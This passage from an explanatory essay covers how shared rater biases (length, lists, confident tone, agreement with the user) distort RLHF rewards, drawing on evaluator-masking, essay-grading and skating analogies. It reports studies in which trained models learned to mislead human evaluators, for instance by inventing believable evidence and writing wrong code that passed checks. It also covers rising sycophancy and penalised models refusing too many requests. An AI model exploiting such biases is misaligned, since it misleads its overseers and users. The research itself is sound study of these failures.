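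Masking replaces 2.5 hours of flattery with 2.5 hours of U, so the office gets no more useful work than before. Yet the average of the two supervisors' scores rises from 51.8 to 57.3. If there were no U and the other numbers stayed the same, masking would have raised productive work from 30 hours to 31.7.

The exact tie comes from giving all four activities the same costs. Masking reduces productive work by an hour if the cost of U rises half as steeply, and increases it by about 0.7 hours if the cost rises twice as steeply. So the benefit of masking depends on how easily workers can do more of whatever wrongly impresses every supervisor, and we can't tell from higher supervisor scores which case applies.

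### Whether masked workers courted everyone

De Janvry and colleagues considered the possibility that masked graduates had simply tried harder to please both supervisors. Coworkers' ratings count against this, because the provincial governments had told the graduates that only the evaluator's opinion would matter, and most graduates didn't expect anyone to survey their coworkers. Doing more favours for supervisors also wouldn't explain the graduates' higher bonuses, which depend on recorded measures such as attendance and night shifts.

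The graduates' own answers support this. In the whole sample, 15% named their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job, and masking lowered that share by 3.0 percentage points (standard error 1.4). The share who named relationships with colleagues barely changed, so we see no sign that masked graduates were trying to please their colleagues instead. Colleagues from the same home county rated graduates a little higher, but by similar amounts in both groups.

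This evidence makes extra personal favours an unlikely explanation. It is weaker against U, which the researchers did not set out to measure. Colleagues share an office with the supervisors and may admire the same empty habits. A graduate who stayed late with little to do could impress both groups, and might earn more too, because bonuses for attendance and overtime partly reward being present. Night shifts at a clinic are harder to dismiss as show, since somebody has to care for the patients, but the estimate for nurses is among the least precise. Nothing in the data shows that masked graduates wasted more time in ways that everybody liked, but the experiment can't rule it out.

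### From two supervisors to a large pool

Masked graduates still knew a lot about their possible judges. They saw both supervisors regularly, knew that each was equally likely to evaluate them, and could do favours for both. With N equally likely evaluators, an hour spent pleasing one of them returns only 1/N of what it would if the worker knew her judge, or 2% with 50 evaluators. The return on U is still γ. In the 40-hour example, moving from two possible evaluators to 50 reduces flattery from 4.5 hours to 2.1 and raises U from 11.5 hours to 13.9.

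Those figures extrapolate from a model. The experiment tested only the change from knowing the evaluator to even odds between two, so it offers no evidence about how behaviour changes as the number of evaluators grows from two to 50. Two people who run the same office may also share a taste that hardly anyone else has. In a pair, that taste looks like a common standard, but in a broad pool it would mostly average out. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that hiding an evaluator discourages targeting than evidence about which habits a large pool would reward.

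The graduates also received an official letter, so they understood that the odds had changed and could adjust at once. A language model instead adjusts through the rewards its answers receive. The experiment supports the claim that masking changes which behaviour is rewarded, but it can't show how quickly or reliably training would find that behaviour.

De Janvry and colleagues note that masking might not improve performance if one supervisor is clearly better at judging the work and the organisation can identify and commit to using that supervisor. Developers who send medical questions to nurses face the same trade-off between hiding the evaluator and using a better one.

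### Essay markers and the reward for length

Standardised essay tests more closely resemble a large rater pool. A student who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, in 2005 had 25 minutes to write an essay for two trained graders she would never meet. She couldn't find out what those two liked, but she could learn what graders generally liked.

Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the scores depended on length. He recalled in an interview carried by WUNC (2005) that he was going through sample essays when he realised he could score them before reading them. He then counted the words in each essay and put the counts in a spreadsheet. According to CJR's *Obfuscate your way to the top*, the shortest essays, at around 100 words, got the lowest grade of one, while the longest, at about 400, got a six. Perelman, who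 had looked at just over 50 essays, told Salon (2005) that length alone would predict the score more than 90% of the time.

A larger study, *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, found a weaker link. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw examined 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the new test. The correlation between word count and score was 0.62, so length accounted for 39% of the variation in scores. The researchers worked for the College Board, which runs the SAT, so they had an interest in the answer. They point out that Perelman used a limited number of essays meant for training graders. Such essays may well be unusually clear examples of each grade, which would strengthen the pattern. But if longer essays always do better in the training examples, the training itself could teach all graders to reward length.

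The correlation was similar across topics and groups of students. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 over six essay questions and from 0.59 to 0.65 over the groups that Kobrin and colleagues compared by sex, ethnicity and first language. One would expect this if most graders rewarded length, or something that usually comes with it.

Some of that reward is surely deserved. Kobrin and colleagues argue that students need a certain number of words to develop an argument, and one essay in their sample got a perfect 12 with 329 words, when the average length was 290. Good writers may also have more to say. The scores alone can't separate these explanations from a bias towards length, just as votes alone can't separate quality from a shared bias.

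One detail does suggest that an essay's appearance affected its score. Some students believed that reaching the second page would help by making the essay seem long. Essays that reached it averaged 7.4 out of 12, against 5.3 for the rest. After Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for the number of words, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. Students who fill more paper with the same number of words may differ in other ways, so this isn't proof. For future research, Kobrin and colleagues propose a cleaner test using essays that make the same argument with the same examples and differ only in length.

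To guard against unreliable grading, the SAT brought in an expert reader when an essay's two graders disagreed by more than a point. This could not catch a shared preference for length, because two graders who both overrated long essays would tend to agree, and their score would stand.

The essay case has no comparison group of students who knew their graders, so we can't tell from it how much anonymity kept students from targeting individual graders. It does show that graders can strongly reward a visible feature even when students know nothing about the individual grader.

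### Figure skating after judges became anonymous

Figure skating, by contrast, hid which judge had given which mark. The International Skating Union made this change when it revised its judging system after vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics. It wanted to disrupt deals between judges, since a judge who promises a good mark in exchange for a favour is harder to hold to the bargain if nobody can tell which mark that judge gave. But as Zitzewitz (2014) points out in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, the change also frustrated most attempts by outsiders to monitor the judges.

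Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when the public could see who had given each mark, with 23 events from 2002 to 2004. He concluded, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, that secrecy further increased favouritism towards skaters from the judge's own country. The Union had changed several parts of the system at once, including the way it combined marks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy, but it gives reason to doubt that secrecy solved the problem.

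Hiding judges worked so differently in skating because the favouritism starts with the judge. In the Chinese townships, the home-county bonus appeared only when the graduate knew her evaluator, which suggests that she earned it through her own behaviour. A skating judge can see who is on the ice, so he can favour a compatriot who has done nothing to win him over. Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) summarises work on another sport, which estimates that an athlete with a compatriot on the jury gains at least 0.3 style points, enough to change almost 20% of final rankings. Keeping a judge's marks anonymous does not remove a preference he already has, and it makes that preference harder to detect.

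Zitzewitz recommended a return to publishing every judge's scores, preferably in a database that independent researchers could search for signs of bias. That would end secrecy altogether, but a judge can be hidden from the person being judged without being hidden from everyone. The masked graduates in China didn't know their evaluator during the year, but the researchers recorded both supervisors' scores and whose score counted. De Janvry and colleagues needed that record to measure the evaluator's advantage and to find that it disappeared. A developer with similar records can check whether particular raters favour particular kinds of answer.

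## Length, formatting, confidence and agreement: what most raters reward

To judge an answer properly, a rater may have to read a source, run code or look up a claim while other answers wait in the queue. She can see much more quickly that an answer is long, neatly formatted, confident or in agreement with the person who asked. Good answers often have these features, so it makes some sense for a hurried rater to treat them as signs of quality. But they can also raise the score of a poor answer, and if most of the pool reacts the same way, they add to the shared bias, b.

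Such a bias can differ in size between the raters, the reward model and the trained policy, so measuring it in one doesn't establish its size in the others. For example, raters might choose the longer of two answers 55% of the time, while the reward model scores the longer one higher in 70% of pairs and the trained policy almost always writes long answers.

### Changing one feature at a time

In ordinary preference data, a longer answer usually has more headings and more facts, so it is hard to tell what the rater liked. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, addressed this by building pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to tone the feature down. Because both answers in the final pair had been rewritten, any general effect of rewriting should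 largely cancel out.

They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models' choices conflicted with people's on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the list pairs.

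These rates should be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. Two judges who each pick the list version 90% of the time, but otherwise choose at random, will disagree on only 18% of pairs. If they each pick the flattering version half the time, they will disagree on 50%. A low rate for lists may therefore mean only that people and models both nearly always choose lists. The human verdict is also quite noisy, because it rests on three votes per pair.

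The correlation between having more of an exaggerated feature and winning the comparison averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so only the model tended to favour these features, and people leaned slightly against them. The average for people includes jargon and vagueness, though, so it doesn't show that they dislike long answers or lists.

### Length

A rater can see how long an answer is before reading it. In an early study of length's effect on training, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding length alone could reproduce most of RLHF's apparent gains. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite a case from that study in which a reward model learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The policy trained against it wrote long answers of lower quality.

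Later work suggests that length alone explains little about any single human choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied Anthropic's public preference data and found that simple features, including length, had weak effects individually but influenced preferences in combination. A weak effect in the data can still matter after training, because the model can make every answer longer.

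The padded answers of Bharadwaj and colleagues give a cleaner measure of undeserved reward, because the extra words were meant to add no substance. The models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time. This preference is modest compared with their preference for lists, but an ideal judge would presumably choose the padded version less than half the time.

Some of the reward for length is deserved. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models' scores rise with length when the added words carry real information. It also cites a finding that the link between length and reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, or about 75 English words. This fits the idea that a very short answer leaves out something useful, while a tenth paragraph adds little. A developer who removed the correlation entirely would therefore penalise some answers for being complete.

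As with the SAT essays, researchers can separate length bias from a preference for substance only by controlling what the extra words do. A reward model is biased toward length if padding an answer raises its score, but not if the score rises only when someone adds a missing step.

### Formatting

Lists and headings let a rater skim, and they make an answer look organised even if its points are in no particular order. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data and found that when only one of the two answers was structured, annotators chose the structured one 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time.

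A reward model could produce the jump from 65.5% to 89.5% without exaggerating people's preference for lists, because it gives each answer a fixed score. If it learned even a small bonus for lists, it would choose the list every time two answers were otherwise equal. Majority voting also strengthens human preferences. If three people each independently have a 65.5% chance of choosing the list, the majority chooses it 72.5% of the time. In the controlled comparison, people chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so there is less reason to blame the reward model for the preference for lists than for the other features.

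The policy can still exaggerate a preference that the reward model has learned correctly, as it did with the 60–40 split over the bakery answers. If the starting model uses lists in 20% of its answers and the reward model always gives lists the bonus that matches a 65.5% preference, training with β = 0.1 raises the share of answers with lists to more than 99%.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) showed that adding biased data amounting to less than 1% of the total was enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format. Further training then exploited that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that biases towards lists, emojis and other markers of style are widespread.

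A preference for lists is also the hardest of the four to call a mistake. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, but an argument in which each point depends on the last can lose its connections when a model breaks it into bullets. An average preference for lists therefore can't show how much of it is bias. Measuring that would require comparing the effect of formatting across kinds of question.

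### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is an example of a large anonymous rater pool. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that an experimental version of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the site, which put it second overall. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the model's answers were long, eager in tone and full of emojis.

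The version that developers could download was a different model, which ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences, and the site changed its rules for entries.

Meta's experimental model could benefit from such a style without knowing anything about a particular voter. Voters write their own questions, so they are not fully hidden from the model, but the traits that drew attention were general ones, as one would expect from training on quality plus shared bias. The fall from second to around 32nd doesn't measure the value of style alone, because the two models may have differed in other ways.

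LMArena already had a partial correction. Since August 2024 it had published rankings with "style control", which adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · difference in style)

The fit estimates γ from all the votes, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style would predict. The original version counted an answer's length and its headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect, about eight times that of lists, which came second. When the analysts left length out, the estimate for lists more than tripled, so much of the apparent reward for lists was for the longer answers that contained them.

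With style control, experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, a much smaller drop than its reputation might suggest. The model may have been good in other respects, or the correction may not have removed the effect of traits it didn't count, such as emojis and an enthusiastic tone. The ranking alone can't separate these explanations.

The correction can also remove real differences in quality. If longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, γ absorbs some of that advantage and a thorough model loses credit for it. A style-controlled ranking estimates which model would win if the measured features were equal, which isn't quite a ranking by quality. LMArena nevertheless made it the default for text in 2025, a reasonable choice for a site trying to discourage padding.

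### Confidence and persuasive errors

An answer without hedges is easier to use. Experts also often speak confidently about what they know, so a rater who can't check a claim may reasonably take a confident tone as evidence that it is true. To test whether this misleads people, Hosking and colleagues (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness. They found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived, and they found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback made models more assertive.

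*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that researchers have since found that reward models also score answers higher for sounding confident. A policy can then get a higher reward by replacing a hedged answer with a confident one, whether or not it has better grounds for the claim. We have less precise figures for this preference than for the preference for lists. The best-known human experiment tested how convincing wrong answers become after training, which involves more than tone.

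Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks where they could check whether the output was correct. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one fitted to earlier judgements of such arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests of their own.

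They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions, from both before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and were paid more for correct judgements. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read in full.

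| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from earlier judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, so almost none of the extra approval was earned. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain why evaluators accepted more wrong answers. In the first setting, evaluators did worse than chance.

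The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained. The trained models had therefore learned to make mistakes that most people in the pool would miss, not just a few with a particular weakness.

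Some of the methods had little to do with tone. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed its mistake. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

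The study has a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage, so they had no way to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The policy was given only a short opening stretch, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

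They reran the setting that used Arena votes with a newer model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they again withheld information from the passage but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on more than the truncated passages.

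Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had milder versions of the same fault, with about 35% of problem descriptions cut short, and nobody has shown how much of its result would hold if this were fixed. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators also work without seeing everything.

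In the flawed reading task, the judge can't see q from the earlier formula, so it can reward only b, and training produces persuasive arguments. Once the judge could check an answer against the passage, honest improvement earned more reward. A human rater who has three minutes to judge an answer based on fifteen minutes of reading lies somewhere between these cases. The figures in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, but they illustrate why a shared bias should do most damage on questions that raters can't check. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

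### Agreement with the user

Raters can share a bias toward agreement, even though what counts as agreeing changes with every prompt, unlike length, formatting and confidence. If most raters prefer answers that side with the user, the policy can please them by doing so in general, and it needs no information about the individual rater. Raters may prefer such answers because correcting someone can seem rude, or because a rater who doesn't know the subject may treat the user's belief as evidence that it is true.

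Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they also found, in existing human preference data, that raters were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's views. This made human judgement a plausible source of the sycophancy, but did not show how much the reward model and later training added.

In more recent measurements by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which used controlled pairs, people chose the flattering version about half the time, so they showed no overall preference for it. Chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, if anything slightly less, but they still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs.

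Those questions were about matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. The failure is clearer on factual questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on questions whose answers they had ranked correctly, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On multiple-choice versions of school maths problems, the models switched to the wrong answer between 25.2% and 86.9% of the time. Two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama switched in 51.0% and 75.6% of cases, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how often a reward model switches to the user's answer.

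Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training will turn such a reward into more sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user implies something false. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false claim. In the notation used earlier, each answer's weight after training depends on e^(r/β). Write m₁ for the average of this quantity over the agreeing answers and m₀ for its average over the rest. Then

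change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the drift penalty is strong, this depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. The paper also shows how a bias among raters towards agreement can create that difference in reward.

Because the factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is unsure, the same reward does more damage then than when the model is nearly certain. Suppose 56% of raters prefer agreement, every agreeing answer gets the corresponding bonus, and β is 0.1. A model that agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before training will agree 74% of the time afterward. A model that starts at 0.1%, because it is almost certain of the facts, will rise only to 1.1%.

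A reward model that penalises agreement on average can still make sycophancy worse. Suppose every correction scores 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score −0.5, but the tenth is charming and scores 2. The average for agreement is then −0.25. Starting from 20% agreement, training has these effects:

| Drift penalty (β) | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19.7% |
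| 1 | 24.3% |
| 0.5 | 59.1% |

When the penalty is strong, the average score matters most and agreement falls slightly, but a weaker penalty lets the policy concentrate on the charming answers. A developer who compares average scores, or tests only light training, could conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy when more training would encourage it.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which a system samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If 20% of a model's answers agree with the user and all of them score higher than the answers that correct the user, choosing the best of four returns an agreeing answer 59% of the time. Selection can therefore enlarge a preference without further training of the model.

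In the experiments, rewards for agreement and correction often differed, and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. The formula describes an ideal optimiser, which real training only approximates. The formula also takes the reward as given, so how much of a particular chatbot's sycophancy comes from its raters must be measured separately.

### Careless ratings that lean one way

A large enough pool of raters averages out the random mistakes that hurry causes, but not mistakes that lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose filtered annotators reversed many verdicts on harm, found that annotators who contradicted themselves more tended to rate prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating.

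Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, but gave 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In a second dataset, someone rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The typical annotator in that dataset gave clearly different scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated, and background and personality were poor predictors of who would be inconsistent.

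The lean towards leniency can come from carelessness rather than lenient opinions. Suppose careful raters give a set of dangerous prompts an average of 80. Someone who answers a third of them at random, with an average of 50 on those, will average 70 overall. Random answers pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, so carelessness makes dangerous things look safer. This has the same effect on the training data as a shared bias, and hiring more equally careless raters would only make the estimate of 70 more precise.

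Shared working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged strain may shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, and that checks for agreement between raters would then miss the problem. This is a hypothesis, and they have no measurements yet. A developer could begin testing it by having the same raters judge some of the same answers under different workloads, to see whether the four features count for more when raters are tired or short of time.

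## Why more raters or a single correction does not remove a shared bias

A developer who notices that raters overrate long answers might hire more raters or subtract the reward for length. Extra raters who share the mistake help much less than the developer might expect from their number. This correction can remove the reward for length, but the policy may then do more of something else that the reward model wrongly favours.

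### What averaging removes

A rater's error on an answer is her score minus the answer's quality. In the earlier notation this is b + dᵢ, the shared bias plus her own taste. Suppose errors vary across answers with a variance of 1, of which b contributes 0.3 and dᵢ contributes 0.7. The errors of any two raters then have a correlation of r = 0.3, because b is the only part they have in common. Averaging the scores of N raters divides the taste part by N and leaves the shared part alone:

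variance of the average error = 0.3 + 0.7/N

If the raters' errors were independent, this variance would be 1/N. Comparing the two shows how many independent raters would be as accurate as N correlated ones. For any correlation r,

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Raters | Worth in independent raters (r = 0.3) | Part of the remaining error that is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% |
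| 10 | 2.7 | 81% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 99.8% |

However many raters the developer hires, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.33 here. The effective pool size used earlier measures a different loss, which occurs when a few people supply most of the labels. In this table every rater contributes equally, and the loss comes entirely from shared errors.

An error that is the same for every answer does not affect the correlation, but it is harmless because it never changes which answer wins. A preference for longer answers does change the winner and, as with careless ratings, hiring more people only makes the estimate of that preference more precise.

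### Panels of model judges

Correlated errors are easiest to measure when the raters are language models, because many models can judge the same items cheaply. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

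The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates as the real panel's members would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer would need the correct labels to identify that member. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, but the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the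 gap between the real panel and independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The result doesn't seem to depend on that kind of task. When the same nine models chose between pairs of chatbot answers, which is closer to what raters do in training, their votes were worth 2.0. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 for ten open-weight models, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of data labelling for online shops, 21 judge set-ups were worth about 2.6 votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between set-ups from the same model family and 0.34 between set-ups from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. A panel can still be worth having, since this one outperformed each of its members.

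Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, roughly twice the figure for models. The estimate draws ten labels at random from the 100 collected for each item and treats the people as interchangeable. It also treats the label most people chose as correct, so it misses any mistake that most people make. The human figure is therefore too high for biases such as overrating length. The models' figure may be too low, because when models are right and most people are wrong, the models are counted as sharing an error.

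### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also combine the scores of several reward models in an ensemble. If one model overrates off-topic answers, the others' scores should offset the error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran an early test of how far this works. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

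Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about answers that one of them had picked as the best of many, especially if they came from different copies. This disagreement makes an ensemble useful. When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble built from one copy raised this to 87.3%, and one built from five different copies raised it to 90%.

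Some failures persisted even with the most varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among the answers raters preferred. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original text. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably reduced the chance of errors.

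Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy towards answers so unlike the preference data that all the reward models misjudge them in the same way. They tried lowering an answer's score when the ensemble disagreed about it, but this can't help when every member makes the same mistake. The list result also suggests that reward models can share a bias that the raters didn't have. Later designs described in *UMM-RM* (2025) reduce the computation ensembles need, for example by attaching several outputs to one shared network. These designs probably lose some variety, given how much less the copies from one pretraining run disagreed.

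### Changing who rates and how

Reducing the correlation between raters can help more than adding raters. If r falls from 0.3 to 0.1, ten raters are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, which is more than any number of raters could provide at r = 0.3.

Giving each rater more time can reduce the shared bias. Suppose a developer has an hour of rating time per answer, and that reading carefully for 15 minutes instead of three cuts the shared part of the error variance from 0.3 to 0.1. Averaging twenty hurried ratings leaves an error variance of 0.335, while averaging four careful ones leaves 0.275. With only half an hour, ten hurried raters would do better than two careful ones on any single answer, at 0.37 against 0.45. But a reward model learns from thousands of answers, which averages out much of the raters' personal taste and none of their shared bias, so careful raters may still be the better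 choice.

Similarly, a rater who can run a program or search a source has less need to judge an answer by its appearance. Checking facts exposes an invented quotation, but it doesn't help a rater decide whether a question needed four paragraphs or a list.

Experts help if they don't share the other raters' mistakes, but selecting the best judges can make the remaining errors more alike. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the seven that remained were worth 1.9 votes, slightly less than the original nine had been worth, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Human experts might have a similar problem. A panel of accountants would catch the missing rent in the bakery plan, but they might all overlook a term the baker doesn't understand.

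### Correcting for one feature

If raters can't be made to ignore length, a developer can try to take it out of their judgements afterwards. The simplest method is to score a fixed set of answers with the reward model, fit a line that relates score to length, and subtract the part that the line predicts:

corrected score = r(x, y) − a · length(y)

Here a is the slope of the line, the average number of points the reward model gives for each extra token. Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the line with a smooth curve, assuming that true quality doesn't depend on length. *One Bias After Another* instead compares the reward model's internal activity on long and short answers to the same prompt, then removes the direction that separates them.

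A reward model can also learn length and quality separately. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one output, or head, of their reward model to follow length and a second to be uncorrelated with it, then trained the policy on the second head alone. That head lost nearly all of its correlation with length and kept most of its accuracy. Some of what the method removed may have been useful, though. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that it more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

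An explicit penalty is the bluntest of these methods. During training, the developer deducts a fixed amount for every token:

penalised score = r(x, y) − λ · tokens(y)/100

With λ = 4, an answer that is 50 tokens longer needs 2 more points from the reward model to get the same total score. The developer chooses λ by hand, so it may not match the size of the bias.

Other corrections change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs that marked the answer with an exaggerated feature as the loser, then trained their reward models further. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The models still disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%.

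AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers, applies the same idea to evaluation. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. LMArena's style control does much the same for human votes. AlpacaEval's adjustment is incomplete, because when researchers told one model to write at different lengths, its length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29%.

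### How a correction can make answers worse

Even a correction that removes exactly the reward added for length can lower quality. Suppose a cautious answer is 0.1 points better than a blunt one, and longer because of its caveats. The reward model adds 0.4 points to the cautious answer for its length and 0.4 to the blunt one for its confident tone. The two biases cancel, so the cautious answer leads by 0.1. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the trained policy gives the cautious answer 73% of the time. Removing only the length bonus puts the blunt answer ahead by 0.3, and the trained policy then gives the cautious answer about 5% of the time.

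The developer now removes the bonus for length. The blunt answer then scores 0.3 higher than the cautious one, and the trained policy gives the cautious answer only 5% of the time. A test of the corrected reward model would show that it no longer favours length, but the policy's answers have become worse.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues use the title phrase to mean a correction that moves the policy from one bias to another. They produced an example by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with a length penalty and scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The training algorithm samples four answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested three penalty strengths (λ), including 0 for no penalty, and trained four models at each strength from different random seeds.

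They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 trivia questions. For each trivia question, the model had to write an answer and state the probability that the answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
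| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But at λ = 8 the model got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence in its answers. None of this happened without the penalty, so ordinary training on this reward model doesn't explain it. The results at λ = 4 were in the same direction but close to the limit of what four seeds can detect. Sycophancy, measured by asking the model whether it was sure, didn't change significantly.

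The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8. "Overconfidence" is a fair description of the result, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from the model giving fewer correct answers, and only 4 from higher confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes words, and that the reward model already favoured confident answers. This fits other research on reward models, but they did not test whether the reward for confidence had more influence on their trained policies. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that the reward for confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The penalty might have damaged the model's recall more directly.

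Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three larger models, and that answer quality still fell late in training. The main remaining problem was a different side effect, with the models refusing too many requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of this but didn't compare refusal rates with those of unpenalised models, so their experiment is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the refusals.

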